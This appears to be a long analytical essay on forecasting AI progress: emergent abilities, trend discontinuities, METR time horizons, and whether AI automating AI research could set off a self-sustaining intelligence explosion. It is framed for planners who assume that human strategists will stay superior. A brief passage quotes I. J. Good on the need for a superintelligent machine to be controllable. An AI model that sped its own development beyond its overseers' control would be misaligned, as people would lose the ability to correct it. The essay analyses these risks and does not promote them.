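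Finally, the rate of growth can rise or fall and stay at its new level. The speed of passenger aircraft climbed quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, uses this example to illustrate how AI progress might stall. A forecaster cannot see such a change in a trend line before it happens, but can notice it after a few new data points and redraw the line. If AI sped up AI research, the rate might keep rising and the forecaster would have to keep redrawing the line.

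### Fifty steps that must all succeed

Threshold effects can make a machine look hopeless shortly before it becomes useful. Suppose a task has 50 steps that must all succeed, and errors are equally likely at each step and independent of one another. A system that gets 10% of steps wrong has about a 0.5% chance of completing the task (0.9^50).

| Errors per step | Chance of completing all 50 steps | Length of task with an even chance of success |
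|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | about 7 steps |
| 5% | 8% | about 14 steps |
| 2.5% | 28% | about 27 steps |
| 1.25% | 53% | about 55 steps |

The error rate halves with each row, so the underlying progress is steady, but the system's success rate on the whole task rises from 1 in 200 to more than half. An evaluator who tried the system on 20 such tasks at the start would have about a 90% chance of seeing it fail every one, and might well conclude that it can't do this kind of work.

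The last column doubles each time the error rate halves. Improving from 90% to 95% accuracy per step adds about 7 steps to the length of task the system can manage, while improving from 97.5% to 98.75%, a gain only a quarter as large, adds about 28. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) applies the same reasoning to language models and warns that scores on short tasks may mislead anyone deciding whether to invest further, because those scores may rise slowly while the length of task the model can complete grows exponentially.

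Real tasks don't follow the table exactly. A system will do better than the table shows if it notices and repairs its own mistakes, and worse if it becomes less accurate as the task goes on. Bengio and colleagues report that leading systems still struggle to recover from basic errors in long pieces of work. A more basic problem is that the forecaster has to know what the steps are, and nobody can write out the steps of handling a naval blockade.

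### Do abilities appear suddenly as models grow?

Since 2022, researchers have argued about whether language models really acquire abilities suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They collected published results and plotted each model's score on a task against the amount of computing used to train it.

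On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training) scored close to zero, but the score jumped at 13 billion. Google's LaMDA made the same jump at 68 billion. On MMLU, the benchmark of exam questions, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

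One of their cases resembles the mistakes that Dreyfus and Hut made about chess and Go. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers thought the model's design or training objective might be the cause, and suggested trying a different one. Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3, later beat chance without that major redesign.

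Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring had created the jumps. Their argument is a version of the 50-step calculation. A language model produces its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words or numbers. Suppose *p*, the chance of getting one token right, rises smoothly as models grow, and a correct answer is *L* tokens long. If researchers give credit only when every token is right, the score is roughly *p* to the power of *L*, which stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. If they count the wrong tokens instead, the expected number is roughly *L* × (1 − *p*), which falls smoothly.

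They tested this on GPT-3 models of four sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The familiar jump appeared when they marked each answer as simply right or wrong, but disappeared when they marked the same answers by how many tokens would need correcting. They also added more test questions and found that even the small models got some answers exactly right, though too few for a short test to detect.

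Schaeffer and colleagues then turned to BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the emergent abilities identified there appeared under only two scoring rules. One requires the answer to match exactly, and the other gives credit only if the model assigns the correct multiple-choice option the highest probability. When the team rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice results using the probability the model assigned to each option, its jumps in performance disappeared too. The team also produced "emergent" abilities in image models by choosing a sufficiently harsh metric.

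Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged that exact matching can hide gradual gains, but considered this an incomplete explanation. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei later replied to critics that people often want the exact answer. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and has little use for a score that gives credit for 37. He thought a smoother score would be valuable if it predicted when models would start getting exact answers, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. He also showed cases in which performance still jumped under measures that give partial credit.

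Both sides accept that a model's chance of getting each part of a task right can improve smoothly while its score on the whole task jumps. They disagree about whether anyone can use the smooth curve to predict when the jump will come. Schaeffer and colleagues mostly showed that progress had been smooth after the jumps had already happened.

Later attempts at prediction have had mixed results. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, fell as models grew, changed direction or rose suddenly. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes training a neural network to predict how other networks will score, but still treats reliable prediction as an open problem.

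*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review from August, finds that better metrics reduce the irregularity but don't remove it. The review also describes a more promising result, that a model's abilities correspond closely to how well it predicts text during training, as long as the training data stay the same. This is less useful for forecasting several years ahead, because developers are unlikely to keep their data fixed for that long. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment, takes a middle position on the original dispute. It argues that the choice of metric, or a mixture of tasks in one score, partly explains many of the reported jumps, but that some reflect real transitions inside the model.

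*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (September 2026) makes the boldest claim. It describes a method for predicting when an ability will appear during training, which passed three blind tests. The method needs a precursor, a measurable change that comes before the ability appears. Researchers know of one for induction heads, small mechanisms that let a language model continue a pattern from earlier in a text, but not for most of the abilities that worry people. Developers also train each of their largest models only once, so they have no comparable runs in which the ability failed to appear. The paper therefore acknowledges that it has not shown the method works on the most advanced models.

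In February, Bengio and colleagues judged that researchers could not yet tell whether new methods would make such leaps predictable. In their example, models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. A forecaster who studied only model size would have missed this improvement, because it came from a new way of using the models.

### Why a jump caused by the metric can still matter

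The blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023) compares the problem to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height she can jump rises gradually as she trains, but her chance of clearing the hurdle goes from almost zero to near certainty over a short period. A graph of her jump height in centimetres would show only gradual improvement, but her ability to clear the hurdle would still change suddenly.

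A planner who needs the whole task done is in the same position. If an army is evacuating a city, a plan with 45 of its 50 steps right may leave a convoy without fuel. The army gets little from AI until nearly every step is right, and soon afterwards it may be able to hand over the job. When partial success is useful, the benefit grows more gradually. A hospital could benefit from software that drafts half of a report correctly, if checking the draft takes a doctor less time than writing the report. Whether a metric exaggerates a change therefore depends on what the user can do with an incomplete result.

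The work of Schaeffer and colleagues is encouraging for the army, since it suggests that apparent jumps in ability often reflect smooth progress that somebody could track. But Windows on Theory adds that people often don't know how to break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts, especially before anyone has solved it. That is a serious obstacle to forecasting progress in complex cognition, which involves the ill-defined problems that people find hardest to break down.

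### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures each jump in years of progress at the previous rate, so that jumps in ships can be compared with jumps in explosives. Suppose a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, which would put it at 610 now. If a new machine reaches 800, the gain of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five of those years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

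The group examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, including bridge spans, book production and the temperature at which materials superconduct. It found jumps of at least ten years' progress in 20 of the trends, and of at least a century's in 15. Because some trends were too noisy or patchy for a departure to mean much, the researchers also judged which jumps clearly broke from the earlier pattern. On this stricter test, ten events caused a jump of more than a century, including the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the George Washington Bridge and nuclear weapons.

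Jumps were much more common in some kinds of measure than in others.

| Kind of measure | Example | Trends examined | Trends with a jump of ten years or more | Such jumps per trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature of a product | Size of ships | 16 | 13 | 4.6 |
| One technical feature | Intensity of light | 8 | 4 | 1.0 |
| How well a product does its main job | Cotton cleaned per person per day | 6 | 2 | 0.3 |
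| Other | Number of books produced | 8 | 1 | 0.6 |

One reason may be that a determined person can push a single feature very far without making the technology more useful. The SS Great Eastern of the 1850s weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It never filled its holds, and it ran at a loss for years before its owners sold it to lay telegraph cable. If AI resembles these other technologies, a jump on one benchmark should be more common than a jump in the value of AI's work. However, six trends are weak evidence for this.

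Forecasters could have foreseen some of the jumps by watching a narrower trend. The first intercontinental ballistic missile, in 1957, could deliver a weapon across the Atlantic at a speed that the previous trend would not have reached for about 500 years. A ballistic missile flies unpowered most of the way, so it must travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the ocean. Grace points out that anyone watching rockets improve faster than aeroplanes could have predicted that the record speed would jump as soon as a rocket could fly that far.

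The study has serious limits. Only two of its trends concern AI. AI Impacts also picked trends in which it suspected a jump, so its counts are at best an upper bound for technology in general. Finally, the results depend on which curve the researchers extend. They put the Great Eastern about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, in which the growth rate keeps rising.

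Neither AlexNet nor Deep Blue was ten years ahead of the trend. AlexNet, the neural network that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead, and there were just two years of earlier results to compare it with. The ratings of the best chess programs rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018, a period that includes Deep Blue's victory over the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The victory seemed sudden to spectators because even a machine that improves steadily passes the champion on a particular day.

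AI Impacts found that, on average, a trend had a clear jump of a century's progress about once every thousand years. At that rate, a single trend would have about a 1.4% chance of one between now and 2040. But a smaller jump could still overturn plans that rely on human superiority. An advance that arrives five years early could be enough, yet it would be too small to count as a discontinuity in the study, where the threshold is ten years of progress. Ten years of progress is also a very large jump in a fast-moving field, since a quantity that doubles every seven months grows more than 100,000-fold in that time.

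Changes in the growth rate may matter more than the jumps. Grace counted 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year until a new material in 1987 put it 140 years ahead of that trend. It then rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace calls the connection a quick observation that somebody should check, but if it holds, a planner who sees a jump should expect faster progress afterwards.

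### Did AI speed up in 2024?

No single benchmark can show whether AI as a whole has changed pace, because the best systems eventually score too high for the test to separate them, which is called saturation. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index avoids this problem by combining scores from many benchmarks on one scale, so it can compare even models with no benchmarks in common. Genewein and colleagues consider this approach a sound basis for extrapolation. However, the units have no natural meaning, so a 15-point gain now may not represent the same gain in useful ability as it did in 2023.

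GPT-4 scored 125.8 on this index in March 2023, OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its table of models. GPT-6 Astra scored 167, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026).

AI progress seems to have moved to a faster rate in 2024 and stayed there. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found, in data running to December 2025, that the best score grew by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. A later Epoch analysis, with data to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024, so there is no sign in this index of a second acceleration. By September 2026, a forecast that extended the earlier trend would have been too low by about two years of progress at the old rate.

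METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, uses a more concrete measure. Its researchers time skilled people on tasks drawn mostly from software engineering, give AI systems the same tasks, and estimate the task length at which each system succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR later corrected its method, which reduced the values for recent models by up to 20%.

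The horizon has grown exponentially, but estimates of the rate vary widely. *Time Horizon 1.1* gives three, depending on the starting year. Later estimates, including those in *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026), put the doubling time at about four months. The UK AI Security Institute estimated 4.2 months in May 2026, using horizons for a higher success rate. The last column below shows how long Claude Opus 4.5's 320-minute horizon would become after three more years of growth at each rate, counting 40 hours as a working week.

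| Basis of the estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, all models since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | About 6 working weeks |
| METR, models since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times | About 10 working months |
| Anthropic, 2026 | About 4 months | 8 times | About 16 working months |
| METR, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | About 13 working years |

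These calculations show how much a forecast depends on where its trend line starts, but they aren't predictions. A trend based on a short period reflects recent conditions better, but it rests on fewer models, so one or two unusual results can change it a lot. The correction to METR's method means the 89-day figure is probably too short. A doubling time of about four months seems most reasonable for now, though the groups that arrive at it used overlapping evidence and Anthropic is describing its own industry.

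METR also can no longer reliably measure the most capable models. In May 2026 it estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, but said that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It did not consider its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust either. These horizons therefore can't show whether progress sped up or slowed down in mid-2026.

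The length of task that AI systems can manage can double quickly without a jump in the underlying skill. In the 50-step example, that length doubled whenever the error rate halved. If AI systems steadily halve their error rates every four months, their horizons will also double every four months.

### Were reasoning models the cause, and were they a surprise?

The leading candidate to explain the change in 2024 is a new training method. In late 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and other developers soon released similar models. Bengio and colleagues explain that such a model learns from its own attempts at problems whose solutions a computer can check. It can also use more computing on a hard question by writing more intermediate steps. They credit this approach with particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software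 engineering and science.

AI's other inputs make the explanation more plausible. Genewein and colleagues describe steady growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency over the past decade. Such growth does not easily explain why the output suddenly grew faster, so something else probably changed, and reasoning models are the most visible change of that period.

The timing fits only loosely. Epoch dates the break to April 2024, months before anyone outside OpenAI could use o1. Only a few models a year set a new record, so the estimated date could easily be off by some months, but progress may also have begun to speed up for other reasons. A single improvement should also have raised scores once and then let the old growth rate return, yet the index was still rising at the faster rate two years later. Developers may have kept getting more out of reasoning by training for it on a larger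 scale, or other improvements may have taken over. A good test would be whether models without this training also improved faster after 2024, and whether the acceleration was confined to subjects with checkable answers.

The basic idea was public by 2022, when Wei and colleagues included chain-of-thought prompting in their list of emergent abilities. In this technique, a user gets a model to write out intermediate steps. It did not help small models, but above roughly 100 billion parameters it began to beat ordinary prompting. An attentive reader could have guessed that developers would try to train models to do this well, but would have found it much harder to foresee how much the training would improve the models.

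Forecasts made before late 2024 suggest that most people did not foresee reasoning models. The 2022 forecasts about Olympiad gold were far too cautious, and so was the War College team's estimate for GPQA, made in the first half of 2024. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, overturned that estimate within months. People who made forecasts at the turn of 2025, after seeing o1, were much closer on benchmarks. Forecasters had quickly included reasoning models in the trend they extrapolated.

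It is unclear how much of this carries over to complex thinking. Bengio and colleagues note that most of the evidence for reasoning techniques comes from mathematics and programming, and that experts disagree about whether the gains will spread. A model can learn from many attempts in those fields because a computer can check a proof or run a program thousands of times a day, but there is no comparable way to test whether a strategy would have ended a blockade.

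## Could AI that does AI research make progress speed up by itself?

Strategy is hard to train AI for because nobody can check the answers, but developers can check the results of much AI research. For example, they can measure whether a new training method produces a better model for the same computing power. If AI systems can do this work, better AI will help produce still better AI. This feedback loop could keep raising the rate of progress.

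In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good described how AI could speed up its own progress. If people built a machine that outdid them at every intellectual task, it would also be better than them at designing machines. It could then design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". He thought people would never need to invent anything else, as long as the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", as quoted in Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?*

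Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that AI that does AI research need not set off an explosion in progress if new ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short. A machine that is twice as good at research will not speed anything up if the next improvement is also twice as hard to discover. But self-improvement can start as soon as AI does a useful part of the research, even if it doesn't outdo people at everything.

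People now call this loop recursive self-improvement, but disagree about what the term covers. Some apply it to any use of AI in building AI, and others only to a system that builds its successor with no human help. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask more narrowly whether progress would keep speeding up even if developers added no more staff or computing power. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration.

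### The growth equation

Economists have a standard equation for research, which Charles Jones published in 1995 and Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI. Let *A* stand for the quality of AI software, measured by how little computing power it needs to reach a given level of ability. If developers can train an equally good model with half the computing, *A* has doubled. Let *R* stand for research effort. Then

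growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

where *c* is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes what extra effort achieves. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make *A* grow twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make it grow only about 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of *A* halves the growth that the same researchers can achieve.

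As long as people do all the research, growth slows unless the number of researchers keeps rising. Economists have found that steady progress has required more and more researchers in industries from farming to semiconductors.

Now suppose that AI does the research, and that the amount it does is proportional to *A*. Replacing *R* with *A* turns the right-hand side into *c* × *A*^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, each improvement speeds up research more than the growing difficulty slows it down, so progress accelerates. If β is larger, progress slows down, even though AI does all the work. Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

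| λ − β | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 87% | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 0 | 100% | 12 months | 10 years |
| −0.2 | 115% | 3.5 years | 20 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. In the top row, the doubling times shrink so fast that they never add up to more than 7.7 years, so the equation gives infinite growth in under eight years. In the bottom row, the same loop with slightly different exponents gradually slows down. The outcome depends on a difference of 0.4 between two numbers that nobody can observe directly.

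### What the equation leaves out

Infinite growth is a sign that the equation no longer describes anything real. In the top row, the thirtieth doubling would take less than a week, but developers need time to train a model and find out whether it is better. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth cannot become infinite unless the time each trip round the loop takes falls rapidly towards zero. Growth can still be faster than exponential without becoming infinite, and that would be enough to upset a plan for 2040.

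Research takes computing power as well as thought. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent only 10% of its research computing in 2024 on the final training of its models, and most of the rest on experiments. If AI researchers produced ideas ten times as fast but the company got no additional chips, most of the ideas would have to wait to be tested. How much this matters depends on how far careful thought can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure that in 2025, but their results were inconclusive.

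Some parts of the work may also resist automation. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing, and AI makes one of them a hundred times as efficient. Training still needs 50.5% of the original computing, so the overall gain is less than twofold, and improving the same process further would save very little. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, because progress speeds up and then stalls until AI can improve the other process too. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare today's research agents to a robot picking apples, and note that many observers think AI is still picking only the low-hanging fruit, meaning the easiest improvements.

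Genewein and colleagues expect limits of this kind to eventually turn any explosive growth into an S-shaped curve, as they do in other finite systems, but say nobody knows at what point the limits will start to matter for AI. If progress levels off only after machines have surpassed human strategists, an army that assumed humans would stay ahead will still have been wrong.

### Estimating the strength of the loop

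When growth is steady, λ/β equals the growth rate of *A* divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency has tripled each year, and that research effort, counting both staff and experimental computing, has also roughly tripled each year. That makes λ/β about 1, which is the border between progress speeding up and slowing down.

They then drop the assumption that AI's research effort rises in proportion to *A*, and instead estimate the links between the two. Better software raises a model's score on Epoch's capabilities index, and models with higher scores are more useful in research. They estimate that the loop sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes research at least 15% more productive.

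The evidence Cunningham and colleagues found suggests that engineers' productivity rises about 9% for each point a model's score increases. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive, which works out to about 9% a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. They also think the gain per point has been rising, so even if the feedback loop was too weak on average over two years to make progress speed up by itself, it could be stronger now.

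The result depends heavily on how fast software has been improving. The published estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list range from 1.5 to 10 times a year, and they use 3. Putting 10 into their formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the required gain from 15% to about 7% per point, which would mean the loop is already sustaining itself. The higher estimate isn't enough to show that it is, because it covers more kinds of improvement and may call for a higher figure for research effort too. Still, with estimates this far apart, the calculation can't settle much. In a July 2026 METR note, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

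Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, is much more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, written in September, he estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, whereas the figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply less than twice as strong. He still expects very rapid progress, and warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also doubt that an explosion is likely. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, they found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

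### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosophers Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make a case that depends less on these exponents. They observe that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and estimate that the total mental work AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. At first this hardly affects the combined total, because AI's share is small, but once AI's share rivals the human one, the combined total grows at nearly AI's rate.

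Suppose AI does 1% as much research as people do, and its output grows tenfold a year. After one year it does 10% as much, after two years it matches all human researchers combined, and after three it does ten times as much. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

The estimate starts from the growth in AI's inputs. More computing and better algorithms together increase effective computing more than tenfold each year, and improvements made after the main training multiply that by roughly three, for a total of more than thirtyfold. Because part of this growth comes from buying chips, AI's research effort could keep growing even if β exceeds λ and progress from software alone would slow down.

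The argument is weakest in moving from computing power to research, because a thirtyfold gain in effective computing need not produce thirty times as many useful discoveries. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be slower where researchers need expensive or lengthy experiments, as in drug development, and faster in mathematics and computer science. Their argument also requires AI to become good enough to replace researchers, and computing to keep growing until then. Cunningham and colleagues list obstacles that could stop that growth, including shortages of electricity and capital, and local opposition, which led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

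Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports a survey in which 23 of 25 AI experts said that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. That it *could* is a very weak claim, since even Naam allows that a major new idea might cause one.

### How much AI research does AI do?

AI companies have published much evidence about this in 2026, but most of it measures activity rather than discoveries. Anthropic's developers produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before the company introduced coding agents, AI systems that write and edit code on their own. According to The Decoder, Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain.

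A METR note from July 2026 estimates how much an eightfold increase in code would raise overall research output. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, a standard production formula gives a 2.8-fold increase (the square root of 8). If AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, the increase is between 2.3-fold and 2.7-fold. It could be lower still, because AI may simply write longer programs.

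People's estimates of how much faster they work with AI are unreliable. In a METR experiment in early 2025, experienced software developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they used AI. But technical workers METR surveyed in 2026 estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. These were different groups, so the results don't prove that anyone was mistaken, but they are a good reason to discount such estimates. METR's February 2026 follow-up found that developers who returned from the original experiment were probably about 18% faster with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% faster to 9% slower. The true gain may have been larger, because the developers and tasks missing from the experiment may have benefited most.

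Anthropic has also tried to measure who directs its AI research. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, it said that its model Claude "leads" 26% of that research, up from under 1% in February. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervise the work that Claude leads. Naam points out that the same data include no cases in which AI completed a research task entirely on its own.

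In the same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI measured its agents' performance itself. People had to step in on more than half of the 4-to-8-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. Naam notes that the models succeeded without help only 86% of the time even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes.

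If a project needs ten such tasks in a row and errors are independent, an agent that succeeds at 86% of tasks has about a 22% chance of finishing the project alone, while one that succeeds at 98% has about an 82% chance. OpenAI's figures therefore support Naam's view that its models were far from running research by themselves, but that could change quickly because a modest gain in success per task greatly raises the chance of finishing a project.

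In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested both the engineering and the judgement that research requires. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the results. Another run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same result. Two cases are very few, and researchers may be harsh judges of a machine's work on their own question. Still, this is the only test described here in which experts outside the AI companies judged finished research.

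### Has the pace already doubled?

Measuring the pace of progress directly avoids guessing how much each bit of AI help is worth. The most thorough attempt so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, including scores for unreleased Anthropic models.

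METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The earlier period already included most of the acceleration that Epoch dates to 2024, so this would be a further doubling.

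Naam argued in September that there was no sign of an acceleration, and public scores supported him. The evidence of acceleration comes from unreleased models. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the rate had not changed apart from one jump. Forecasters outside the companies may therefore be relying on a trend that is already out of date.

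METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. It also saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck ahead. People still directed the research, and AI mostly assisted them.

The size of the acceleration is much less certain than the headline suggests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. The index also measures well-specified tasks, not the ill-defined ones that make up complex thinking.

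Outsiders can't check the most important evidence either, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that publishing the details would help others speed up too. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to know by how much. METR took no payment, but Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and news of accelerating progress may well appeal to investors.

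Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which the company meets when overall progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5. In November the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks it already has (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

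Even a confirmed doubling would not prove that the loop can sustain itself. If AI made every researcher twice as productive and then stopped improving, progress would speed up once and then gradually slow as ideas became harder to find. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a formal model in which progress can be rapid without a self-amplifying loop, and the loop can become self-amplifying before progress visibly speeds up. To tell these cases apart, METR would have to find the rate of progress still rising after several more generations of models, with no matching increase in staff or computing power.

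### Would the acceleration reach strategy and judgement?

AI could become much better at AI research without becoming a better strategist. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that improve AI software from the broad ones that matter in the rest of the economy, and AI needs only the narrow ones to keep speeding up its own progress. They think narrow abilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term. The acceleration would show up in programming, mathematics and other work that computers can check, while progress in messier fields could remain slow.

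Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, expects AI to automate AI research quickly. He argues that this research resembles the kind of mathematics AI now does well, where a system persistently tries a very large number of approaches. If he is right, the feedback loop will get stronger, but it is still unclear what it will produce. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, questions the common inference that general superintelligence would follow soon after companies automate AI research. Cunningham and colleagues suggest it might if a narrow system searching for better benchmark scores discovered how to make models learn from far fewer examples, which would help in fields such as strategy, where examples are scarce.

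A forecast that humans will stay superior can fail even without an explosion in AI progress. Suppose a planner in 2026 correctly judges that machines need fourteen more years of progress at the past rate to match experienced commanders, and so assumes that people will stay ahead until 2040. If progress in the relevant abilities runs 1.3 times as fast, machines will match the commanders in about 2037. At twice the rate they will do so in 2033, and at three times the rate in 2031. None of these cases requires a surprising discovery or a mistake about how far the machines had to go.

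## Which human advantages might survive a breakthrough?

Faster progress matters only for abilities that machines would eventually gain. If machines can never do some kinds of thinking, or if people should keep certain decisions even when machines would make them better, planners could still rely on people for those tasks after a breakthrough. The arguments for this range from mathematical proofs to points of law, and a different kind of surprise could undermine each one.

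### Limits in principle

Dreyfus, who was wrong about chess, also argued more broadly that people use context to understand an ambiguous remark, without listing its possible meanings and ruling them out one by one. He thought a programmer would have to replace this skill with rules, then add rules for when each rule applies, and so on without end. This is a good objection to machines that follow written rules, but language models learn from examples how context changes meaning, much as AlphaGo learned a substitute for a player's feel for the position. The breakthrough that could defeat his argument has therefore already happened. The argument still holds only where the machine doesn't have the context, as when an adviser knows what a minister hinted at over dinner.

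The mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose bases his argument on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorem applies to any consistent set of axioms that is rich enough for arithmetic and that a computer could list. Gödel showed how to construct a true statement that nobody can prove from those axioms. Penrose argues that a mathematician can see that the statement is true, so her understanding can't be the working of any such system. As Guerzhoy (2026) explains in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Penrose claims that thought is a kind of computation that ordinary computers cannot perform.

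The usual reply to Penrose is that Gödel's statement is true only if the axioms are consistent, and a mathematician cannot be sure of that for a system as complicated as her own mind. A machine can also prove that *if* the axioms are consistent, the statement is true, and she may not be able to establish more than that. Even if Penrose is right, he would still have to show that strategy or diagnosis uses the same special ability. A machine could plan a campaign better than any general without refuting his argument, so the argument doesn't show that human planners will stay superior.

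Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, say they "formally prove" that creating human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable. This means that as the problem grows, the computing time it needs soon exceeds what any realistic computer could supply. They conclude that AI systems of the near future can be "at best decoys".

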